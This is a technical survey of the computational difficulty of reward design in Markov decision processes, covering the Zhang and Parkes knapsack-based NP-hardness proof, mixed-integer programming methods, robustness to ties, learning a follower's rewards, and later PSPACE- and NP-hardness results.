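# The computational difficulty of robust reward design, and approximation algorithms for it

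## The reward design problem and the terms needed to discuss its difficulty

Reward design is the problem of changing another party's behaviour by adding rewards to the situation in which that party makes its choices. A leader with a limited budget announces bonuses, and a follower then does whatever gives it the most total reward. The problem is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and a second player responds to it. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, called reward design "policy teaching" and had in mind a teacher with a limited supply of gold stars.

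This section uses a navigation app as its running example, taken from *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024). Drivers want the fastest route, but the app's operator may want them to try a little-used road or pass a shop that has paid for advertising. The operator can't force drivers to take these routes, but it can offer coupons to those who do. It must decide where to offer them on a fixed budget. The best placement is hard to compute, and much of the theory concerns what an efficient algorithm can still guarantee.

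### The model

A trip is a sequence of choices, and the standard model of such a sequence is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$ (here, the junctions), a set of actions $A$ (the roads out of each junction), and a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also has transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, which leave room for luck such as a closed road. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average over a horizon of $H$ steps:

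$$V(\pi,R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R(s_t,\pi(s_t))\right].$$

Some authors let the process run forever instead. They multiply a reward received after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so that the sum stays finite.

Reward design places two reward functions on the same process, $R_F$ for the follower and $R_L$ for the leader. The follower alone picks the policy, and that one policy determines what both of them earn. Without bonuses the follower plays its default policy $\pi_0$, which maximizes $V(\pi,R_F)$. The leader can add a non-negative bonus $b(s,a)$ to any action in any state, after which the follower maximizes $V(\pi,R_F+b)$. The leader's problem is then

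$$\max_{b\ge 0,\ \pi}\ V(\pi,R_L)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',R_F+b),\qquad \text{cost}(b,\pi)\le B,$$

where $B$ is the budget. The first constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, so this is a two-level, or bilevel, problem: the leader sets $b$, the follower best-responds, and the leader's payoff is whatever that response happens to earn under $R_L$. Bonuses do not reduce the leader's payoff in this formulation. Only the budget restrains them.

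Ben-Porat and colleagues work through a small map with known transitions, so that each policy amounts to a route. Three of its routes matter:

| Route | Worth to the driver, without bonuses | Worth to the app | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| The app's favourite | 6 | 5 | 2 |

A budget of 1 is too small to get the driver to take the app's preferred route, so the best the app can do is put the whole sum on the compromise route. That raises the route's value to the driver from 7 to 8, equal to the default's, and raises the app's payoff from 2 to 3.5.

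On a map this small, one can try every route. In general, the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Zhang and Parkes scaled their method to problems with 20 states and 5 actions, which have $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, policies. Finding bonuses that induce a given target policy is a linear program, which can be solved with fast algorithms. But the leader does not know in advance which policy to target. Many policies would satisfy the leader, only some of them can be induced within its budget, and there is no convenient order in which to search them.

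### What counts against the budget

The formula above leaves $\text{cost}(b,\pi)$ open because the literature uses three different rules.

Zhang and Parkes attach bonuses to states and cap what the leader expects to pay out. If the follower plays the target policy $\pi$ from the start state, the expected discounted sum of the bonuses it collects must not exceed the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t b(s_t)\right]\le B.$$

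They also cap the bonus at each individual state. Ben-Porat and colleagues attach bonuses to state-action pairs and cap the total that the leader offers, $\sum_{s,a}b(s,a)\le B$, whether or not the follower collects it. The third rule, from *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), lets the leader place bonuses only on a selected set of states $S_d$ and caps the sum over that set, $\sum_{s\in S_d}b(s)\le B$. The paper's main application is network security, where a defender (the leader) plants fake hosts to lure an attacker (the follower). A cap on what the defender installs suits this case because a fake host uses resources even if no attacker visits it.

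The same bonus can use very different amounts of the budget under different rules. Suppose the app posts a coupon worth 5 on a road that the driver reaches with probability one in ten. The coupon uses 5 of a posted budget but, ignoring discounting, only 0.5 of an expected-payment budget. The expected payment can also be the larger amount. A bonus of 1 in a state where the follower stays forever uses 1 of a posted budget, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the expected payment is 10.

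The leader's influence also depends on whether it places bonuses on state-action pairs or on states. A bonus on a state-action pair rewards the follower for one particular turn at a junction, whereas a bonus on a state rewards it for being at the junction, whichever way it then turns. With state bonuses, the leader can favour one turn over another only through the states to which the turns lead. If it is allowed to place bonuses on only a few selected states, there may be policies that it cannot induce, however large the bonuses.

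The choice of rule affects the complexity of the problem because it determines how the costs of separate changes in behaviour combine. A coupon at a junction shared by many routes counts once against a posted cap, however many routes it makes attractive, but it counts against an expected-payment cap in proportion to how often the driver collects it. In a more technical example, Ben-Porat and colleagues can tell whether a policy is affordable from one number, the follower's loss compared with the default, when every action has a known outcome and a unit of bonus costs the same everywhere. If some bonuses cost more per unit than others, that test fails and their algorithm has to track the cost separately. A hardness proof or an algorithm therefore applies only to the rule it was proved for, until a separate argument extends it to another.

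Without a cap, a leader that can put bonuses on every state-action pair can induce any policy it likes, and the only remaining problem is to do so cheaply. If the leader also subtracts the bonuses from its own payoff, the problem is no longer trivial, and Zhang and Parkes listed its complexity as open in 2008. They found that the capped problem is just as hard when the leader subtracts the bonuses as when it doesn't.

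### Thresholds and ties

The leader's payoff does not grow smoothly with the bonus. The smallest example, again from Ben-Porat and colleagues, has one junction and two roads. Turning right is worth 1 to the driver and 0 to the app, and turning left is worth the reverse. The app offers a bonus $b$ for turning left, so the driver compares $b$ with 1.

At $b=0.99$ the driver turns right and the app earns nothing, as if it had offered nothing. At $b=1.01$ the driver turns left and the app earns 1, and raising $b$ further does not increase this. The threshold equals the gap, which is 1 here. The gap is the amount the follower loses by taking the target action in a state instead of the default action, if it follows the default policy afterwards.

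Larger problems behave the same way but have many thresholds. The leader's payoff is constant while the follower's best response stays the same, and it can jump by an arbitrarily large amount when the best response changes. The usual numerical methods for two-level problems fail here because they improve a solution by small steps, and a small step doesn't change the payoff unless it crosses a threshold.

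What happens at exactly $b=1$? Both roads are now worth 1 to the driver, who may take either. Wu and colleagues give names to the two extreme answers. The optimistic value of a set of bonuses is the leader's payoff when the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the pessimistic value is the payoff when the follower breaks them against the leader. If $\text{BR}(b)$ denotes the set of the follower's best responses to $b$, then

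$$\text{Opt}(b)=\max_{\pi\in \text{BR}(b)}V(\pi,R_L),\qquad \text{Pess}(b)=\min_{\pi\in \text{BR}(b)}V(\pi,R_L).$$

At $b=1$ the optimistic value is 1 and the pessimistic value is 0. Game theorists call the optimistic solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the pessimistic solution a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

Ties are the normal case in reward design, because a leader with a limited budget pays no more than it must, and the least it can pay is the amount that makes the follower indifferent. The compromise route in the table above was one such tie. Most formulations, including the two-level problem as stated here, assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Ben-Porat and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption loses generality, and they address it by adding a tiny bonus that makes the follower strictly prefer what the leader wants. Zhang and Parkes similarly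 offer a version in which the target action must beat every other action by a small fixed amount.

Both remedies need some spare budget, and Wu and colleagues construct a grid on which there is none. The follower can walk to a goal worth 3 or to a goal worth 2, and the leader may place a bonus of at most 1 on a square along the way to the lesser goal. The leader earns 1 if the follower passes through that square. Placing the full bonus raises the follower's total for the lesser goal to 3, which ties the two goals and leaves no budget to break the tie. The best optimistic value on this grid is 1 and the best pessimistic value is 0, so the leader's entire reward depends on how ties are assumed to be broken. On a second grid, some routes tie under every possible bonus because they collect the same rewards. Those ties are harmless because the leader earns the same from each route. The leader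 therefore needs all of the follower's best responses to be equally good for it, which is a weaker condition than having a unique best response.

Small errors also matter most at ties. A driver who values a coupon of 1 at only 0.99 turns right. A coupon of 1.2 would still work if the app misjudged its value to the driver by almost 0.2. Wu and colleagues call this tolerance the margin.

### The vocabulary of hardness

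Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. Similarly, in reward design, one can quickly solve the follower's MDP and compute the leader's payoff for a given set of bonuses, but finding good bonuses may take much longer.

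A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The usual way to prove this is a reduction, which is a fast translation of any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new problem, so that solving the new instance also solves the original. To show that reward design is hard, one translates a hard problem into a reward design problem, not the reverse. Zhang and Parkes did this with the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit.

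A weakly NP-hard problem is hard only when the numbers in its input can be very large, while a strongly NP-hard problem remains hard even when they are all small. A budget of one million, for example, takes seven digits to write down, but an algorithm that fills in a table with one row for every possible budget needs a million rows. Such a table is practical if the numbers stay small. Knapsack is weakly NP-hard, so a reduction from knapsack alone cannot rule out a table-filling algorithm for reward design.

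Many weakly NP-hard problems have a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS). This is an algorithm that takes a tolerance $\alpha$ and returns a solution worth at least $1-\alpha$ times the best one, in time polynomial in the input length and $1/\alpha$. Strongly NP-hard problems generally have no FPTAS unless P equals NP, at least when the payoffs are whole numbers of moderate size.

A bicriteria approximation also relaxes the budget. It spends somewhat more than $B$, but its payoff is still compared with the best payoff for budget $B$. Ben-Porat and colleagues use "bi-criteria" for an algorithm that overspends slightly and falls slightly short of the best payoff. They call another of their algorithms an FPTAS, although it matches the best payoff for $B$ only by spending $B(1+\alpha)$. In the stricter usage, that guarantee is bicriteria too.

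A guarantee that allows even a one per cent overspend may be useless to a leader that cannot overspend, as the two-road example shows. Suppose the app has exactly 1 to spend and its algorithm can spend $1+\alpha$ times the budget it is given. To stay within its means, the app must run the algorithm with a budget of $1/(1+\alpha)$, but the best possible payoff for any budget below 1 is 0.

When theorists call an efficient algorithm for reward design "unlikely", they mean that none exists unless P = NP. Whether P = NP is still an open question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to live to see a proof. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists also believe P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine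 in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent, a day after Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the analogous conjecture for algebraic circuits.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it, and OpenAI announced its own refutation. Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis are no longer supported. Those that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected, because a running time of $2^{o(n)}$ can still outgrow every polynomial. Little has changed in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables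 and clauses.

Whether P equals NP might also not determine which problems can be solved in practice. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, as Computational Complexity notes, or P might differ from NP while existing software works well on the instances people care about. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, it rules out a method that is fast on every reward design problem, but it doesn't establish how hard any particular map, classroom or computer network will be.

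## 2008: Zhang and Parkes prove reward design NP-hard

Zhang and Parkes proved reward design NP-hard by turning every instance of the knapsack problem into a reward design instance. Each item becomes a task that the follower can do or skip. The item's value is what the leader gains from the task, its weight is what the follower loses by doing it, and the weight limit is the leader's budget for rewards. The follower gains nothing from the tasks and skips them all by default, so the leader has to offer rewards for each one it wants done.

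Take three tasks that are worth 60, 100 and 120 to the leader and cost the follower 10, 20 and 30. The budget is 50.

| Tasks done | Bonuses needed | Worth to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 60 |
| Two | 20 | 100 |
| Three | 30 | 120 |
| One and two | 30 | 160 |
| One and three | 40 | 180 |
| Two and three | 50 | 220 |
| All | 60 (over budget) | 280 |

The best affordable choice is tasks two and three, which are worth 220 and use the whole budget. These numbers are a standard classroom example, and Bowdoin College's lecture notes *Dynamic Programming* use them to show why buying in order of value per unit of cost can fail. That ratio is 6 for task one, 5 for task two and 4 for task three, so a leader following this rule buys tasks one and two for a total value of 160, and the remaining 20 is not enough for task three. Slides from the University of Otago add that every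 selection containing the first item is suboptimal, even though that item has the highest value per unit of cost.

### The chain

In the reduction, Zhang and Parkes express this choice as an MDP with a start state $s_0$, two states for each task $i$, and a terminal state. This makes $2n+2$ states for $n$ tasks, or 8 in the example. The state $s_i^1$ means that the follower took task $i$, and $s_i^0$ means that it didn't. The follower has two actions, "take it" and "leave it". From the start it moves to $s_1^1$ or $s_1^0$, from either of those to $s_2^1$ or $s_2^0$, and so on until it has decided on every task.

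Both states in a pair lead to the same two next states, so taking task one doesn't make task two easier or harder, just as packing one item doesn't change the weight of another.

The rewards are zero everywhere except in the "took it" states, where

$$R_F(s_i^1)=-c_i\gamma^{-i},\qquad R_L(s_i^1)=v_i\gamma^{-i}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the weight of item $i$ and $v_i$ its value. The follower reaches the $i$-th pair of states after $i$ steps, so the process discounts rewards there by $\gamma^i$, and the factor $\gamma^{-i}$ cancels this discount. Without it, later tasks would count for less and the instance would no longer match the knapsack. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, for example, the three tasks carry penalties of 20, 80 and 240 when the follower does them, which are worth 10, 20 and 30 when discounted to the start.

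Suppose the leader adds a bonus of $c_i\gamma^{-i}$ to $s_i^1$. This raises the follower's reward there to zero, the same as in $s_i^0$, so the follower is indifferent and breaks the tie in the leader's favour by taking the task. Discounted to the start, the bonus uses $c_i$ of the budget and the task is worth $v_i$ to the leader. A set of tasks $T$ therefore uses $\sum_{i\in T}c_i$ of the budget and is worth $\sum_{i\in T}v_i$, so choosing the best set within the budget is again the knapsack problem.

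Zhang and Parkes say only that this bonus is sufficient. The reduction also requires it to be the smallest sufficient bonus, because otherwise the leader might achieve more than the optimal knapsack value. The following derivation is this report's own and isn't in the published proof. A follower about to decide on task $i$ compares two states with identical futures, so it takes the task only if the immediate reward in $s_i^1$, including any bonus, is at least the reward in $s_i^0$. The reward in $s_i^0$ is just the leader's bonus there, which can't be negative. The bonus on $s_i^1$ must therefore be at least $c_i\gamma^{-i}$, and bonuses elsewhere in the chain can't reduce that amount.

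The corrected rewards grow exponentially along the chain, but this doesn't make the translation too slow, because the number of digits needed to write $\gamma^{-i}$ grows only in proportion to $i$. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), which uses nearly the same chain to prove that a different planning problem is hard, notes that the construction has polynomial size for any fixed rational $\gamma$.

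### How far the proof reaches

The proof depends on the assumption that the follower's policy specifies a single action in each state. If the follower could instead randomize when indifferent, in whatever proportion suited the leader, the leader could offer all three bonuses and have the follower always do tasks one and two and do task three with probability two thirds. The expected payment would be $10+20+20=50$ and the expected gain $60+100+80=240$ (own derivation). The Bowdoin notes give the same figure, 240, for the fractional knapsack problem, in which one may pack part of an item. Taking items in order of value per unit of weight solves that problem exactly, so this chain does not establish hardness for a follower that randomizes under a cap on expected payments.

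Under a cap on posted bonuses, randomizing doesn't help, since the leader must post the full 30 for task three however rarely the follower does it. The chain works under a posted cap if the follower's cost for task $i$ is changed to $c_i$, without the correction for discounting (own derivation). The follower compares the two states of a pair at the same moment, so a bonus of $c_i$ is just enough, and the posted total is again the weight of the knapsack. In 2024, Ben-Porat and colleagues published a hardness proof for the posted cap that also reduces from knapsack but uses a tree instead of the chain.

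Later papers disagree about whom to credit. Wu and colleagues attribute the hardness result to Ben-Porat and colleagues and cite Zhang and Parkes only for their solution method. But Ben-Porat and colleagues write that earlier work had shown the problem to be NP-hard. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Zhang and Parkes, and *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) had already described an existing knapsack proof for a leader who has a limited budget and knows the follower's rewards. Zhang and Parkes proved the result first, in 2008. Wu and colleagues have some reason to cite Ben-Porat and colleagues, who also cap the bonuses that the leader posts.

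Zhang and Parkes extended their proof to a leader that subtracts the bonuses from its payoff. They raised the leader's reward for each task by the amount the task will cost it. In the example, the tasks become worth 70, 120 and 150, and after paying 10, 20 and 30 the leader is left with the original 60, 100 and 120. The budget still makes the choice difficult. Without a cap, the leader would buy all three tasks, so this chain can't settle whether the uncapped problem is hard, which they left open.

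### Why the proof leaves room for approximation

Knapsack is only weakly NP-hard because of a table-filling algorithm, shown below on the three-task example. Each row allows one more task than the row above, and each entry is the most the leader can gain with the budget at the top of the column.

| Tasks considered | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
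| One and two | 0 | 60 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| All three | 0 | 60 | 100 | 160 | 180 | 220 |

To fill in the last entry, the leader can either skip task three and keep the 160 from the row above, or pay 30 for task three and add its 120 to the best result for the remaining 20, which is 100. The second option gives 220. The number of steps is proportional to the number of tasks times the budget, so the method is fast unless the budget is very large.

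The same table gives an approximation scheme for large numbers. The scheme first rounds every value down to a multiple of $\alpha v_{\max}/n$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest value of any item. It then indexes the table by total value instead of budget and records the smallest budget needed to reach each total. Rounding reduces each chosen item's value by less than $\alpha v_{\max}/n$, so the total loss is less than $\alpha v_{\max}$. If each item fits in the bag by itself, the optimum is at least $v_{\max}$, so the loss is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the optimum. After rounding, there are only about $n^2/\alpha$ possible totals, however large the original numbers are.

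*$(1-\epsilon)$-Approximation of Knapsack in Nearly Quadratic Time* (2023) traces such schemes back to Ibarra and Kim in 1975 and presents one that runs in about $n+(1/\alpha)^2$ time, up to logarithmic factors. *Weakly Approximating Knapsack in Subquadratic Time* (2025) defines these schemes as returning a selection that respects the weight limit, so a leader on the chain can get within one per cent of the best payoff without overspending.

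So an equally good scheme for every reward design problem would not contradict the 2008 proof, because on the chain it would only approximate knapsack, which computer scientists have known how to do for half a century. A proof of strong NP-hardness would be a much more serious obstacle. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, explains that when all payoffs are whole numbers, an FPTAS can be turned into an exact algorithm that is fast for small numbers by setting the tolerance so low that the permitted error is less than 1. Such an algorithm can't exist for a strongly NP-hard problem unless P = NP.

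The easy approximation on the chain doesn't carry over to other decision processes either. It assumes that each task's value, and the bonus needed to induce it, don't depend on what else the follower does. In a general MDP, one bonus can alter many decisions, and the same task can require a small bonus after one history and a large one after another.

### With a fixed target, a linear program finds the bonuses

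Most of the difficulty disappears if someone tells the leader which policy to aim for. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, a workshop paper, gave a linear program for that case, and Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, developed the approach at conference length. For a target policy $\pi_T$, the program minimizes the expected discounted payment subject to

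$$(P_{\pi_T}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}(R_F+b)\ \ge\ \varepsilon$$

for every action $a$ other than the target action. The matrix $P_{\pi_T}$ holds the transition probabilities when the follower obeys the target policy, and $P_a$ holds them when it takes action $a$ everywhere. The product $(I-\gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}(R_F+b)$ is the list of what each state is worth to a follower that keeps to the target from then on. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the target action lead on average to better states than $a$ does, by at least $\varepsilon$. Ng and Russell had derived this condition in 2000 for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring rewards from observed behaviour.

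The condition is linear because the target policy is fixed, so both matrices are known and the bonuses $b$ are the only unknowns. If the policy is also unknown, the program contains products of unknowns and is no longer linear.

In the three-task example with $\varepsilon=0$, the program would show that inducing tasks two and three takes 50 in bonuses, and that inducing all three takes 60, which is over the budget. The program is fast for any one set of tasks, but the leader has to run it for every set it might want. There are 8 sets with three tasks and about $10^{15}$ with fifty. Ben-Porat and colleagues attribute the hardness mainly to having to select the bonuses and the follower's best response at the same time.

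### The mixed-integer program

To search over policies, Zhang and Parkes added variables that represent the choice of policy and handed the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here the variable $X_{sa}$ is 1 if the follower takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, and exactly one of these variables equals 1 in each state. The follower's side of the problem becomes

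$$Q_F(s,a)=R_F(s)+b(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')V_F(s'),$$

$$Q_F(s,a)\ \le\ V_F(s)\ \le\ Q_F(s,a)+M(1-X_{sa}),$$

where $Q_F(s,a)$ is the follower's value for taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, $V_F(s)$ is the value of the state, and $M$ is a large constant.

Suppose that two actions in some state are worth 7 and 8 to the follower, and that $M=100$. The left-hand inequality makes $V_F(s)$ at least 8. If the solver sets $X_{sa}=1$ for the better action, the right-hand inequality makes $V_F(s)$ at most 8, so it equals 8. If the solver picks the worse action, $V_F(s)$ must be at least 8 and at most 7, which is impossible. For an action the solver does not pick, the term $M$ makes the right-hand limit too high to have any effect. The binary variables can therefore only describe a policy that is a best response.

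The program contains two more sets of values of this kind, one for the leader's payoff and one for the expected payment. These are used only to evaluate the policy that the follower picks, so they omit the requirement that the chosen action be the best one. The solver then maximizes the leader's payoff while keeping the payment within the budget.

Once the solver has fixed every $X_{sa}$, the rest is a linear program again. A problem with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 binary variables. A solver avoids trying every policy they can encode by temporarily allowing fractions between 0 and 1. This gives an upper bound on what a whole group of policies could achieve, and the solver discards the group if the bound is below the best solution it has already found. A needlessly large $M$ spoils these bounds, since even $X_{sa}=0.99$ would leave $V_F(s)$ free to exceed its proper value by $0.01M$.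 Zhang and Parkes therefore compute $M$ from the range of possible rewards:

$$M=\frac{b_{\max}+\max_s R_F(s)-\min_s R_F(s)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $b_{\max}$ is the cap on the bonus at any one state.

### An early device for robustness

As written, this program assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The stricter version that Zhang and Parkes offer adds one constraint:

$$V_F(s)-Q_F(s,a)+\varepsilon X_{sa}\ \ge\ \varepsilon.$$

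The condition holds automatically for the chosen action, and for any other action it requires the follower to lose at least $\varepsilon$ by switching.

This gives some protection against errors in the leader's model as well as against ties. In their convergence proof, Zhang and Parkes show that the follower still chooses the intended policy if its true reward in every state lies within

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}$$

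of the leader's estimate. An error in one state's reward can recur at every later step, which is why the tolerance shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In their experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 and $\gamma$ was 0.7, so the tolerance was about 0.002 per state, where reaching the goal was worth between 1 and 2 to the follower. That is enough to break ties but not to absorb a realistic mistake about someone's preferences.

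The constraint can also reduce the leader's payoff substantially. In the three-task example with $\gamma=\tfrac12$, inducing tasks two and three with slack $\varepsilon$ requires $50+0.75\varepsilon$, which exceeds the budget for any positive $\varepsilon$ (own derivation). The leader must instead induce tasks one and three, which requires $40+1.25\varepsilon$ and fits the budget for any $\varepsilon$ up to 8. Its payoff drops from 220 to 180, which is also the best pessimistic value.

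The constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. It applies in every state, including those where all actions lead to the same next state, such as at the end of the chain. No bonus can make one of two identical actions better than the other, so the program has no solution unless the modeller removes the duplicate. Zhang and Parkes's workshop paper gives another case, a process with two states and the actions "stay" and "move". Staying in both states is a best response only if the two are equally good, so no bonuses on states can make the follower strictly prefer that policy. Bonuses on state-action pairs would solve this, because the leader could reward staying directly.

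Zhang, Chen and Parkes took the idea further in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. They assume from the outset that a follower with several best responses picks the worst one for the leader. They also define an "$\epsilon$-robust output", a set of best responses that all remain best responses when each of the follower's parameters shifts by up to $\epsilon/2$. This is close to the margin that Wu and colleagues later studied, but Zhang and colleagues needed it to prove that a leader could learn an unknown follower's preferences in finitely many steps.

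### Learning what the follower wants

Everything above assumes that the leader knows the follower's rewards. If it doesn't, watching the default policy helps only a little. A reward function that explains a policy still explains it when all the rewards are multiplied by a thousand, and a follower that is indifferent to every outcome is consistent with any policy. The leader needs to know the scale of the rewards to decide how much to pay. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a car buyer, whom a five-dollar discount won't sway.

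In their method, the leader makes offers and learns from the responses. It guesses a reward function that fits everything it has seen and under which some bonuses within the budget would strictly induce a better policy than the best so far. It then offers those bonuses. If the follower does something unexpected, the leader can rule out the guess and every reward function within the tolerance given above, since they all imply the same behaviour. The response also adds new inequalities of the Ng and Russell type, which usually rule out many more. If the follower does what the leader predicted, the guess may still be wrong, but the leader now has a better policy and considers only guesses under which it could improve that policy by at least $\kappa$.

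Neither outcome can recur forever, because wrong guesses use up a bounded space of possible rewards and the leader's payoff can't rise without limit. When no acceptable guess is left, the leader's best result so far is within $\kappa$ of the most it could have achieved with $\varepsilon$-strict bonuses. The procedure assumes that the follower responds to each offer without trying to influence later ones. A follower that saw the pattern might hold out for a larger bonus, and the 2008 conference paper leaves such strategic followers to later work.

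The guaranteed number of rounds depends heavily on whether the target policy is fixed. Suppose there are 20 states and the largest possible reward is 1,000 times the tolerance. Filling the space of reward functions then takes about $1000^{20}$, or $10^{60}$, small cubes, so an argument that eliminates one cube per round gives a finite bound that is too large to be useful. For a fixed target, Zhang and Parkes gave a much smaller bound in the workshop paper. If the leader always guesses the centre of gravity of the remaining space, each failed offer removes at least a fraction $1/e$ (about 37 per cent) of its volume. This lowers the bound to about 300 rounds in the same example. Computing the exact centre is intractable, but averaging random samples works almost as well and takes polynomial time.

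They had no such guarantee for a leader that must also choose the policy, and in that case each round requires solving a mixed-integer program. Zhang, Chen and Parkes later used binary search on the leader's payoff to reduce the number of times the leader must improve it. If the payoff can range over 10 units and $\kappa$ is 0.01, the leader needs at most about 10 improvements instead of as many as 1,000. The number of wrong guesses remains the larger problem.

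### The experiments

Zhang and Parkes tested both parts of their method on a simulated child walking home from school. The child can step in any compass direction or stay put, enjoys the park, dislikes the road and discounts the future. Without added rewards, the child goes to the park and stays there. The parents want the child home, preferably without a stop at the park, and can offer limited rewards along the way. Zhang and Parkes deliberately chose a budget that was usually enough to get the child home by way of the park but rarely enough to prevent the detour.

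On a 2.4 GHz Pentium IV, the commercial solver CPLEX took about 20 seconds for problems with 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes for problems with 20 states, so the time roughly doubled with each added state. If that rate continued, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more states in the same time. Running time also varied with the rewards, because it depended on how easily the solver could find the best target policy. Instances with completely random rewards, for example, tended to have an attractive state near the start.

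Learning took far fewer rounds than the worst-case bounds. Zhang and Parkes compared four ways of choosing the next guess and offer on problems with up to 16 states, averaging over 10 instances and stopping any run after 50 rounds. The best method picked a guess well inside the set of rewards still possible, then chose bonuses that would induce the predicted policy with as much slack as possible. It needed fewer than 7 rounds on average at every size. All four methods averaged under 15 rounds on the larger problems, though aiming only for the highest payoff did poorly on the smaller ones. Ten instances of one invented setting are weak evidence about other followers, but they suggest that computation was a tighter limit than the number of learning rounds. With a fixed target policy, where each round needs only a linear program, they reported about 10 rounds on average for a simulated advertising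 network with up to 100 states.

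## 2020 to 2025: hardness results for followers with unknown motives or imperfect choices

Zhang and Parkes proved that reward design is hard even when the leader knows exactly what the follower wants and the follower always chooses the best policy. Between 2020 and 2025, other researchers dropped one or the other of these assumptions. Some of the resulting problems are harder than knapsack, but one has a polynomial-time algorithm even though the follower makes mistakes.

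### A follower of unknown type

In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu consider a leader that knows the possible types of follower, each with its own reward function, but not which type it faces. An online shop, for example, may know from past sales that its customers fall into three groups without knowing which group a new visitor belongs to. The leader makes its offers one step at a time, can base each offer on everything the follower has done so far, and pays only for actions the follower takes. It has no budget cap, but it must bring the follower to a target state with the highest achievable probability, whatever the follower's type, and it tries to minimize the expected payment to the most expensive type.

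The follower is myopic, meaning it takes the action with the highest immediate reward, including any offer. Savas and colleagues chose this model for simplicity and showed that a follower that plans a fixed number of steps ahead is no easier to steer. Their follower also breaks ties against the leader, so every offer has to exceed the threshold by a tiny amount.

They proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and an efficient algorithm for a PSPACE-hard problem would imply P = PSPACE, a stronger claim than P = NP.

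The proof translates a game about a logical formula into an incentive problem. One player sets the variable $x_1$ to true or false, an opponent sets $x_2$, the first player sets $x_3$, and so on. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false or $x_5$ is true", and the question is whether the first player can make every clause true whatever the opponent chooses. In the incentive problem, the leader makes the first player's choices by paying the follower slightly more than 1 to move to a "true" or a "false" state, and fair coin flips set the opponent's variables.

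Each clause becomes a follower type. The follower starts on a track to a dead end and switches to a track to the target as soon as some variable makes its clause true. The leader must get the follower to the target with certainty without knowing its type, so the leader's offers must make every clause true after every sequence of coin flips. The right offer for $x_3$ may depend on the coin flip for $x_2$, so a complete plan can have exponentially many branches. This is why the problem is probably not in NP.

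One number in the published proof needs correcting (own derivation). The proof sets the price of bribing a follower to switch tracks at $n+1$ for $n$ variables, just above the leader's spending limit of $n$. But the limit applies to expected spending, and the leader may rarely have to pay the bribe. With six variables and the single clause "$x_2$ or $x_4$ or $x_6$ is true", the coin makes all three false one time in eight, so the first player can't guarantee a win. Yet the leader can stay well under the limit of 6 by paying about 3 for its own three moves and a bribe of about 7 one time in eight, for an expected cost of about 3.9. A price of $(n+1)2^{n/2}$ fixes this, because each sequence of coin flips has probability $2^{-n/2}$, so a bribe after even one of them adds $n+1$ to the expected cost. This price takes only about $n/2$ more binary digits to write, so the translation is still fast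 and the theorem holds.

The problem becomes easier if the leader has to fix its offers in advance. Such a plan is short enough to write down and check, which puts the problem in NP. Savas and colleagues proved two versions NP-complete, meaning that they are in NP and also NP-hard:

| What the leader may offer | Complexity | Hard problem used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Offers that depend on the history | PSPACE-hard | Quantified satisfiability |
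| Fixed offers in each state | NP-complete | Travelling salesman path |
| A fixed offer for one action in each state | NP-complete | Set cover |

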